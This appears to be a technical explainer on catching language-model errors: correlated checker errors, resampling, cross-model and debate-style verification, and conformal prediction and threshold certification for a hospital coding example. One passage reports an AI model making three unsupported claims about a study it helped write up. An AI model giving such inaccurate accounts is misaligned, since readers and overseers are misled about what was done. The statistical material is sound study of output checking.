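A second check catches fewer errors when both checkers tend to be wrong on the same cases. The usual case for a second check relies on multiplying the two error rates, which assumes that the errors are independent. If two checkers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If half of each checker's errors fall on the same cases, both are wrong in 50 in 10,000, which is fifty times as often, even though each checker is still wrong only 1% of the time.

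In the earlier formula, u is the chance that the second checker is wrong *given that the first one was*. It is 1% if the two checkers' errors are independent and 50% if they share half their errors. A second checker's error rate on ordinary cases doesn't show which of these applies.

When two checkers are both wrong, a disagreement between them can still expose the error. If one codes a note as asthma and the other as bronchitis when the patient has neither, the note goes to a person. The error goes undetected when both assign the same wrong code, or when a checker that can only approve or reject a code approves a wrong one.

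### Asking the same model again

The easiest second check is to sample the same model again. Repeated samples share the model's training and the wording of the question, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. If the model gives a particular wrong answer half the time, five more samples will all repeat it in only 3% of cases, but if it gives that answer 95% of the time, they will all repeat it in 77% of cases.

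*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited a model that Apple lets developers build into apps, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's own device. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions, but its scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). Repeated sampling was the only method in the audit that worked well.

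A user could not have spotted the errors by reading the answers either. A classifier given 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging words, separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. Response length helped somewhat on school mathematics problems (0.68) but not on trivia (0.51). Agreement among five sampled answers separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on the mathematics problems.

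The researchers then had the system withhold any answer on which the samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the system accepted 29 answers (28.2%), of which 24 were right. This raised accuracy from 42.7% to 82.8%. The check removed 54 of the model's 59 errors, but also 20 of its 44 right answers.

Missing only 5 of 59 errors would be good enough for the hospital, if it could also review almost half of its correct top-scoring notes. But this model was wrong more often than right and its confidence scores were all near certainty, so many of its confident errors were probably guesses, which vary from one sample to the next. With a better model and a more informative score, most guesses will score low enough to go to review already. The errors that still get top scores are more likely to be ones the model repeats from sample to sample.

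*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi and colleagues) tested several measures of certainty as filters for errors on questions the models were able to answer correctly. The measure based on sampling repeated answers left the most errors in place. Stronger models can also repeat the same wrong answer. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 graduate-level science questions eight times each. All eight answers matched on 142 questions, and 12 of those unanimous answers were wrong.

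### Rewording the question

Rewording a prompt changes the input as well as the random choices, so it might avoid a mistake that recurs when the same prompt is repeated. The switch from polar bear to Arctic fox shows that wording can matter a great deal.

In *HACK*, however, confident errors were less sensitive to wording than other errors. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by token probability and compared a model's confident errors under different styles of natural prompt. On the harder question set, 26% to 41% of the questions with a confident error under at least one of two styles had one under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5% to 14%.

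If the two styles produced similar numbers of confident errors, about 41% to 58% of the confident errors under one wording recurred under the other. A check that reworded the question and accepted only confident, matching answers would then miss around half of them. That would lower the hospital's floor from 0.5% to roughly 0.25%, still well above its target. With semantic entropy as the confidence measure, 23% to 42% recurred, so the result depends on the measure as well as the wording.

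The leading models' results on *Humanity's First Exam* look more hopeful because their failures were inconsistent within each group of variants. They don't show that repeating a question would expose an error, though, since the variants can differ in objects or layout as well as wording. A model may count the mugs correctly in one picture but miscount those in another every time, and an operator who has only the second picture can't discover the error by asking again.

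### Looking inside the same model

Probes can also serve as a second check. *HACK* compared several remedies for errors that models made with certainty despite knowing the correct answer. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer did worst, filters based on certainty did somewhat better, and probes did best. A further probe, trained on data in which 65% of the examples were confident errors, beat the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points but still missed many confident errors.

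Ren and colleagues change the model instead of checking its output. Using fewer than 50 examples, they look for attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that contribute to confident wrong answers. Switching off six to eight of these heads improved calibration on five multiple-choice tests and preserved accuracy. They tried this only on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the method can't help a hospital that uses a closed model.

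### Asking a second model

A model from another company has different training, so its errors should be more independent. *HACK* offers some support for this. It compared pairs drawn from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using only questions that both models in a pair knew. The two models shared 9% to 16% of the errors that either made.

For two models with similar numbers of errors, that means each shared about 17% to 28% of its errors with the other. A second model would have exposed roughly three quarters of the first model's errors, close to the 80% the hospital needs. The overlap was still larger than it would be if the models' errors were independent, since two models that each miss a random 5% of the questions would share only about 5% of their errors. These figures also leave out questions that one or both models didn't know, where shared gaps in training data could make the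 overlap larger.

Sánchez's audit gives figures for frontier models, but they depend heavily on the grading. Sánchez counted a model as right on a question if most of its three attempts with the full folder were right, and then compared the six companies' models in pairs. The correlation φ between two models' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two models with the same error rate e,

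P(both wrong) = e² + φ·e(1 − e).

| | Original grading | Provisional regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ across the 15 pairs | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Share of failed questions that at least four of the six models failed | 47% | 14% |
| Joint errors per 10,000 cases if e were 1% | 44 | 22 |

A failed question here is one that at least one model got wrong. The last row applies the formula to the earlier example, where independent checkers made 1 joint error per 10,000 cases. Under either grading, a second model would be far less useful than multiplying the two error rates suggests.

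Grading mistakes probably account for part of the higher correlation. If the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its format, it may do so for several models at once, which looks like a shared error. The 46 answers that a more tolerant program accepted came from only 10 questions.

Part of the correlation reflects ordinary difficulty, since a question that takes five linked look-ups is harder for every model than one that takes two. Sánchez therefore declines to draw any conclusion about how well a combination of models would work. The models failed between a fifth and a third of these questions, and φ could be quite different where errors are rare. An operator needs to know how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes among top-scoring cases, and a correlation over all cases doesn't measure that.

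### A verifier that argues with the answerer

A second model can examine the first model's argument instead of answering the question itself. Sedoc and colleagues took this idea from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a skeptical verifier questions a more powerful prover.

The prover chooses an answer and breaks its justification into three to five checkable claims. The verifier then accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must defend the claim and may change its answer. The exchange lasts at most 12 verifier turns. An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

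In mathematics, such a procedure can guarantee that a false claim almost never survives. That guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because a prover may defend a mistake persuasively and a verifier may miss it. Sedoc and colleagues therefore measured how often the accepted answers were right. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a broader and harder test of expert knowledge.

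| Prover and verifier | Test | Acceptance rate | Accepted answers right | Other answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro | GPQA Diamond | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
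| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On its own, the argument was no better than repeated sampling. Sonnet's unanimous answers covered 72% of the science questions and were right 91.5% of the time, and both figures are higher than those in the first row. The verifier was useful because its mistakes differed from those of repeated sampling. It rejected 8 of the 12 unanimous wrong answers. It accepted 13 wrong answers, but sampling had shown disagreement on 9 of those. On the 107 questions that passed both checks, 96.3% of the answers were right.

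It makes sense that sampling and the verifier catch partly different errors, because sampling tests whether the model keeps giving the same answer and the verifier tests whether the reasons are coherent. The verifier in this comparison had to issue at least one challenge before it could accept.

In the same comparison, the verifier rejected 27 of the 130 right answers on which all eight samples agreed, as well as the 8 wrong answers. If it rejected right and wrong codes at the same rates on the hospital's 60,000 top-scoring notes, it would accept about 47,400, including 100 with wrong codes. The error rate among accepted notes would fall from 0.5% to 0.21%, about twice the target, and people would have to review about 12,600 more notes.

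That estimate rests on only 12 errors, and catching 8 of them is compatible with a true catch rate from about 35% to 90%. The hospital would have to label about 2,400 top-scoring notes to collect even 12 confident errors at a rate of 1 in 200.

A model needs to be competent in a subject to check another model's answers in it. When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the answers it accepted were right *less* often than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. With a stronger pair of models from two companies, accepted answers were right more often than the rest overall, but in engineering they were right 31% of the time and the others 56%. There were only 25 engineering questions, so that reversal may be chance.

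A verifier can also reject correct answers. Flash-Lite rejected 43% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers on the science questions, but 90.7% of the rejected answers were right. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced it, with an average of 14 rounds of argument and repeated attempts allowed, the acceptance rate rose from 57% to 75% and accuracy among accepted answers stayed at 97.3%. This took about 29 model calls per question instead of 4.

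Accepted answers were 29 points more accurate than the others when Haiku was the verifier, but only 14 points more accurate when Sonnet argued both sides in a single response. A model that lacks the relevant fact has little basis for challenging its own claim.

### Checks outside the model

A database lookup or a calculation doesn't depend on what any language model has learned. If the hospital's system writes a code that doesn't exist, a lookup in the official list catches it however confident the model was. A program can also compare a code with the patient's age, laboratory results or prescriptions, or recompute a total on a bill. The check in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's study was especially complete because a program checked every step of a proof, and a valid proof leaves nothing else to verify.

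Most outside checks detect only some kinds of error. A check that a code is valid will accept the code for type 1 diabetes even if the patient has type 2. A recomputed total can also be wrong if the model miscopied one of the amounts the program adds up. If simple rules could detect 30% of the 300 confident errors, they would catch those 90 very reliably and leave the other 210, for an error rate of 0.35%.

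Sánchez reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the audit paper, produced accurate tables of results but also made three unsupported claims about how the study worked. One was that the study contained no questions requiring long chains of look-ups. A program that compared the numbers with the result files would have passed the tables and missed all three claims. Sánchez found them by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the source documents.

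For answers based on documents, Sánchez proposes requiring a "receipt" for each claim, a pointer to a specific place in a fixed file that another person can open and check. An ordinary citation isn't enough, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support the claim. The hospital could have its system mark the sentence in the note that justifies each code, and have a program confirm that the sentence exists. Deciding whether the sentence supports the code still takes judgment, and a language model making that decision could share the first model's errors.

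Outside checks also make errors, and a program repeats its errors every time, as Sánchez's grading program did when it rejected correct answers. A person reviewed 25 answers that the program had accepted and found all of them correct, but with a sample that small, up to about 13% of the accepted answers could have been wrong.

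## What conformal prediction guarantees

A second check can lower the error rate, but the hospital still has to show that the rate is low enough. Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get a statistical guarantee from labelled cases, and it works with any model and any score. But it returns a list of codes for each note, and the guarantee is about how often such lists contain the right code.

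Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the main theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders and focus on split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. It leaves the model unchanged and requires only a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training.

### Building the sets

*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on 16 MMLU subjects. The paper uses the model's rescaled probabilities for the four answer letters. The method has three steps, and α is the share of sets that may miss the correct answer.

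1. Give each of the n calibration questions a score, 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q.
3. For a new question, return every option whose probability is at least 1 − q.

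Here are nine invented calibration questions.

| Probability of the correct option | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

If α is 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.55 and the method returns every option with a probability of at least 0.45. On the Nobel question, the set contains both Sinclair Lewis and Upton Sinclair if the model gives them 0.50 and 0.46, but only Lewis if it gives him 0.97. If no option reaches 0.45, the set is empty, which counts as a miss.

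Kumar and colleagues used half of each subject's questions for calibration and the other half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With α at 10%, in every subject about 90% of the sets contained the correct option. The sets were larger in subjects that were hard for the model, such as formal logic, than in easy ones such as marketing.

### Why it works

The proof requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from the same pool meet this condition.

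The correct option of the new question has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. Suppose no two scores are equal. If all n + 1 scores are sorted together, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. The set contains the correct option exactly when the new score is no higher than q, the k-th lowest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the k lowest of all n + 1. So

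P(the set contains the correct answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is the set coverage. It differs from the acceptance rate, which the selective prediction literature also calls coverage. Rounding up adds less than 1 / (n + 1) to the set coverage, and ties can only raise it.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model or the score, though a better score makes the sets smaller. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid sets, but those sets are random collections of answers, just large enough to contain the right one at the guaranteed rate.

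### What a strict target costs

The method needs a calibration score in position k, so k can't be larger than n. If it is, the method has to return every option. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, make this explicit by adding an infinite score to the calibration scores. When k is n + 1, the threshold is that infinite score, and every option passes. Avoiding this takes at least

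n ≥ 1/α − 1

calibration cases. For a set coverage of 99.9%, that is 999. With 998, the hospital would get the full list of codes for every note. If the sets could miss only once in 100,000 notes, it would need 99,999 labelled notes.

Even with 999 calibration notes, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so the model's worst case determines the size of all later sets. The hospital's system makes 300 confident errors per 100,000 notes, so a random sample of 999 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the model gave the correct code for that note a probability of one in a million, every later set would include all codes with at least that probability, which could be dozens even for an easy note.

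The "+ 1" in the formula for k matters at strict targets. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled notes and takes the 999th lowest score, which is the plain 99.9% quantile. A formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives an average set coverage of 999 / 1,001, or 99.8%, so the sets would miss twice as often as the target allows. With the "+ 1", k is 1,000 and the average coverage is 99.9%.

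These figures are averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but it draws only one. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that coverage varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which they consider good enough for most purposes.

The relative variation is much larger at 99.9%. With 999 calibration cases, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds x is

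(1 − x)^999,

because the rate can be that high only if none of the 999 scores falls in the worst fraction x of all scores. There is a 37% chance that the sets miss more often than 1 in 1,000, and a 5% chance that they miss more than three times as often. The guarantee still holds, since luckier draws make up for the unlucky ones.

### From sets to single answers

The hospital needs one code per note. If it accepts only the notes whose sets contain a single code and sends the rest to a person, the guarantee for the sets doesn't apply to the accepted notes alone.

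Suppose 1,000 prediction sets have 95% coverage, so 50 of them miss the right answer, and 500 of them contain a single answer. The coverage guarantee is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 10% when acting on those single answers. The rate is 0% if all the misses are among the larger sets and 10% if all 50 are among the single-answer sets.

In general, if a share a of the sets contain a single answer, at most α / a of those answers are wrong on average. As a crude way to accept 80% of its notes with an error rate of 0.1%, the hospital could set α to 0.08%. But lowering α also makes the sets larger. At most 80 sets in 100,000 could then miss the right code, so the threshold would have to be loose enough to include the right code for at least 220 of the 300 confident errors. That threshold would also let wrong codes into many sets that previously held only the right one, and far fewer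 than 80% of the sets might still contain a single code.

In most of the subject areas Kumar and colleagues tested, single-answer sets contained the correct option close to 90% of the time, about as often as larger sets did, so misses may not concentrate in single-answer sets in practice. The model was also right much more often on questions with single-answer sets than on the test as a whole. Set size therefore works as a rough confidence score, but about 1 in 10 of the single answers was still wrong, and the theorem does not rule out a higher error rate among them.

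*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) proposes getting a single answer by asking the model again with only the options in the set. This can help if the removed options were distracting the model. It can't help if the correct option was removed, and the guarantee doesn't cover the model's choice among the remaining options.

### Averages over cases

Set coverage is also an average over cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is 90%. At 99.9% coverage, the hospital's sets may miss the right answer 100 times a month. If a rare disease accounts for 100 notes a month, the sets could miss on all of them and still meet the guarantee. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) warns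 that language models calibrated this way may do systematically worse on the most safety-critical cases.

Angelopoulos and Bates note that the three-step method above gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, in which a case's score is the total probability of all options from the most likely down to the correct one. For a new case, the method adds options to the set, from most to least likely, until their total probability reaches the calibrated threshold. This usually spreads the misses more evenly, but doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular group.

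The hospital would prefer a guarantee for each note, known as conditional coverage. No method can provide one without making assumptions about the data, unless it returns almost every code. Suppose the right code for a new note is asthma, and imagine a second world that is identical except that the right code for this exact note is sepsis. Clinical notes almost never repeat word for word, so the calibration set would almost certainly be the same in both worlds, and the method would return the same set of codes. To be valid in both worlds, that set must contain asthma and sepsis with 99.9% probability each. The same argument applies to every other code.

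*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes a general theorem of this kind. For numerical predictions, where the set is a range of values, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that the range must have infinite expected length. Researchers have since looked for weaker guarantees that are still useful, but *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that even relaxed versions of the problem are inherently difficult.

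The second world is unrealistic because similar notes usually have similar codes. A method that relies on this can do better in practice, but its guarantee then depends on how similar the correct codes for similar notes are.

To guarantee coverage for each group, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend running the whole procedure separately for each one, so that each has its own threshold. The hospital could do this by department or by age band. Each group needs its own 999 calibration notes for 99.9% coverage, so 20 departments would need almost 20,000. A department that produces 100 notes a month would take ten months to collect them. Coverage within a group is still an average, so the sets could keep missing the right answer for one kind of patient in a department that meets its target. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* builds on a method by Gibbs and colleagues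 that extends the guarantee to a collection of functions chosen by the user. These functions can describe overlapping groups, such as departments and age bands.

### Candidate sets for generated text

Free text has too many possible answers to score each one, as one can for a multiple-choice question, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of responses by sampling them from the model one at a time. The procedure discards a response if it is too similar to an earlier one or its estimated quality is too low, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The researchers calibrate all three thresholds on labelled prompts.

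They guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, at least 1 − ε of new prompts get a set of responses that contains an acceptable one. They set δ, which allows for an unlucky calibration set, to 5%. They tested the method on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports. An X-ray report was acceptable if a program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. The average miss rate never exceeded the target in these tests.

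The method can only return responses that the model generates, and Quach and colleagues sampled at most 20 per prompt. In a simplified case where each sample has the same probability p of being acceptable, getting at least one acceptable response with probability 1 − ε takes log ε / log(1 − p) samples. For an ε of 0.1%, that is 10 samples when p is 50% and 66 when p is 10%. Quach and colleagues therefore report results only for values of ε achievable with 20 samples.

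*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if none of the samples is acceptable for W of n calibration questions, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below W / (n + 1). For example, if the right code is missing from all the samples for 3 of 1,000 calibration notes, the limit is about 0.3%, three times the 0.1% that a 99.9% target allows. Discarding such questions from the calibration set, as some earlier methods did, hides this limit but does not remove it.

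Wang and colleagues also calibrated the number of samples. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, four open models failed to produce an acceptable answer on about 8% to 9% of trivia and medical questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) instead changes the score, using the model's internal representations to judge how reliable each sampled answer is. A better score can make the sets smaller, but it can't add an answer the model never produced.

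### Removing doubtful claims

A doctor who wants one report has little use for a set of 20 alternatives. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single response and make it less specific. They have GPT-4 split its response into separate claims and score each one by how often it reappears in five other responses. They then delete every claim that scores below a threshold and merge the rest.

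For each calibration response, the method finds the lowest threshold such that all remaining claims are true at that threshold and every stricter one. It then uses the usual adjusted quantile of these values as the threshold for new responses. By the same proof as before, at least 1 − α of the new responses contain no false claims, provided α is at least 1 / (n + 1).

The researchers themselves checked the claims in responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The share of fully correct responses rose from about 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for search questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, and the method kept most of the claims. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, it deleted his date of birth and award nominations but kept his newspaper career.

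These results correspond to error rates of 5% to 20%. The tests of the guarantee used half of each dataset for calibration. With 25 calibration cases, the target error rate α can't be lower than 1 in 26, or 3.8%. The standard deviation of correctness across random splits was about 9 percentage points.

An empty response counts as correct because it contains no false claims. That is reasonable for a biography, which is often still useful after losing half its claims, as most of the biographies did at the 80% level. But a diagnosis code is a single claim, so deleting it means the hospital gets no code for that note, and every note declined this way would count as a success under the guarantee.

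Deleting claims is also harder when they depend on each other, as the steps of a proof do, because a true conclusion isn't much use without the steps that support it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the approach to reasoning.

### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, come closest to what the hospital wants. Their system either gives one answer or declines. The confidence score is the number of extra samples that agree with the answer, according to the model itself. If W is the number of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly at a given threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

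(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For a new question, the probability that the system answers *and* is wrong is then at most α, again averaged over calibration sets. The researchers tested this with a Gemini Pro model, setting α to 5% and 10% on puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, and to 10% and 20% on trivia questions. Agreement among samples worked much better than token probabilities on the puzzles, where answers were often long, but the two worked about equally well on trivia.

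But the limit applies to all questions, including those that the system declines. With α at 0.1%, the hospital could have up to 100 wrong codes per 100,000 notes on average. If it accepted the codes for 80,000 notes, up to 0.125% could be wrong, close to its target. If it accepted only 10,000, up to 1% could be wrong, ten times the target. Declining more notes makes the guarantee easier to meet but doesn't necessarily make the accepted codes more reliable.

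Labeling errors also limit the guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a program to label whether each answer matched the reference, and checked 100 labels per dataset by hand. They concluded that the true error rate on the puzzles could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate. That margin is as large as their strictest target and fifty times the hospital's target.

Newer work tries to limit the error rate among the accepted answers directly. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) derives such a limit by multiplying scores for the successive parts of a response, but the derivation assumes perfect calibration, treating the product as the exact probability that the response is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also replaces answer sets with single answers that have a controlled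 error rate. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, do the same with a target of 15%, though their guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows indefinitely.

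## Certifying the error rate among accepted answers

The hospital needs to limit the error rate among the notes it accepts, and the limit must hold for the one calibration set it has. Let R(τ) be the true accepted error rate at threshold τ, meaning the rate over an endless supply of similar notes. The hospital uses its labelled notes to choose a threshold τ̂, and it wants

P(R(τ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The target error rate α is 0.1% in the running example. The failure allowance δ is the permitted probability of choosing a threshold that gives an error rate above α, often 5% or 10%. If many hospitals drew their own labelled notes and followed the same procedure with δ at 5%, at most about 1 in 20 would end up with an error rate above 0.1% among accepted answers. If a hospital's data don't support any threshold, the hospital accepts no answers, which doesn't count as a failure.

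Each new certificate adds another chance of failure. A hospital that certifies a threshold from fresh labels every month, allowing a failure probability δ of 5% each time, has up to a 46% chance of using at least one bad threshold in a year. Dividing δ by 12 would keep the yearly chance below 5%.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods limit the error rate among accepted answers only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Conformal prediction sets have the same limitation. A hospital that happens to draw an unrepresentative calibration set can therefore miss its target by a wide margin without any warning.

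Other methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted in a batch, counting a batch with no accepted answers as zero. Jin and Candès (2023) compare each new case with the calibration cases to get a p-value, which is small when there is strong evidence that the answer is right. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then determines which p-values are small enough to accept the answer. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for language models called conformal alignment.

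A system can have a low false discovery rate even when a much larger share of its accepted answers are wrong, because the rate counts periods with no accepted answers as zero. Suppose a system accepts no notes in nine months out of ten, and 1% of the codes it enters in the tenth month are wrong. Averaged over the ten months, its false discovery rate is 0.1%, even though 1% of all the codes it enters are wrong.

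### Testing thresholds from strictest to loosest

For one threshold fixed in advance, certification is a standard problem about proportions. Suppose the threshold accepts m calibration cases and w of them are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U is the error rate at which w or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

P(Binomial(m, U) ≤ w) = δ.

With no errors, this simplifies to U = 1 − δ^(1/m). The threshold passes if U is at most α, so a threshold whose true error rate is above α has at most a δ chance of passing.

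The operator usually wants to try several thresholds and keep the loosest safe one. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled cases and both α and δ set to 5%.

| Threshold | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| Errors | 0 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Observed error rate | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Upper bound | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

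The procedure starts at a threshold of 0.99 and works down. The thresholds 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 pass, 0.90 fails, and the procedure stops. The operator can use 0.95 and accept about 30% of cases. The operator can't use 0.85, even though the bound there is below 5%, because the procedure stopped before reaching it.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a short proof that stopping at the first failure limits the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above α, to at most δ. The scan starts with the strictest threshold, so it can't certify any unsafe threshold unless the strictest unsafe one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds for any number of thresholds, and the proof doesn't assume that error rates rise as the threshold falls.

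The operator must fix the order and the starting point without looking at which answers were wrong. If the scan starts at a threshold that accepts only 20 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 14% even if all 20 answers are right, so the scan stops at once without certifying any threshold.

When a certificate is wrong, the true error rate is much more likely to be slightly above the target than far above it. Suppose the hospital certifies its 0.1% target by finding no errors in about 3,000 accepted notes. A threshold with a true error rate just above 0.1% would pass this test 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 0.25% of the time.

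### Why the best-looking threshold is unsafe

Without the bound, choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target can select one whose true error rate is too high. A threshold whose true error rate is exactly at the target will have an observed rate at or below the target about half the time, and choosing the loosest one that passes favors thresholds whose observed error rates were low by chance.

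*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested systems that return a decision with a probability. For each of many languages, it chose the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. For gpt-6-luna, the error rate on new cases was still above 5% in 49% to 62% of the combinations of language and data split, depending on the number of labels.

Computing an upper bound for every threshold and then choosing the loosest threshold that passes is better, but still breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 thresholds are all slightly unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thresholds on the same score share many cases, so the real probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. In the example, this approach would choose 0.85.

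One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the K thresholds at δ / K. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* proves that the loosest threshold to pass is then safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With five thresholds, each test in the example has a failure allowance of 1%, and only 0.99 and 0.97 pass, so the operator would accept 200 calibration cases instead of the 300 that the scan allows. But the thresholds don't have to be tested in order, so one that fails by chance can't stop looser ones from passing.

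The correction also raises the minimum amount of data needed. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates that with ten thresholds, a 10% failure allowance and a 10% target error rate, a threshold must accept at least 44 cases to have any chance of passing. A single threshold fixed in advance would need 22.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* also warns that its guarantee covers one configuration at a time. If the hospital tries five models and three prompts on the same labelled notes and keeps the combination that lets it certify the most answers, it has again made a choice that the guarantee doesn't correct for. It can avoid this by using separate notes to choose the model, the prompt and the score before it certifies anything.

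These corrections are easy to leave out. The theorem in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* divides δ by K, but the paper's printed algorithm uses the full δ at every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes. The baseline in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) is an overall threshold chosen the same way from 100 candidates. It was allowed to miss its target in 5% of trials but missed it in 9% to 11%.

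Salem and colleagues attribute the excess errors to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. That explanation is doubtful, because a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size and only becomes looser with less data. The missing correction probably explains part of the excess, and noise in the test half probably explains some of the rest, since an observed error rate can exceed the target even when the true rate is just below it.

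### How the methods compare

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. Lin and Dong explain that its standard guarantee controls the loss only on average and requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that it can only move in one direction as the threshold changes. The loss in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' conformal abstention method is monotone, since a stricter threshold can never make the system give more wrong answers. But a stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted answers by rejecting right ones, so that rate isn't monotone.

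However, the name "conformal risk control" does not reliably indicate which guarantee a procedure provides. Kotte and Salem et al. both use it for procedures that test thresholds with a failure allowance δ.

Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, handles losses that can rise or fall as the threshold increases. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. It certifies the thresholds where that hypothesis is rejected after correcting for the number of tests. The scan and the Bonferroni correction are two ways to apply it.

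*COIN* uses this approach for single answers from language models. It computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and chooses the loosest threshold that, like every stricter one, keeps this bound within the target. With a target of 15% and a 5% allowed chance of exceeding it, Qwen2.5-14B's accepted answers had an average error rate of 14.2% on commonsense questions and 12.6% on trivia.

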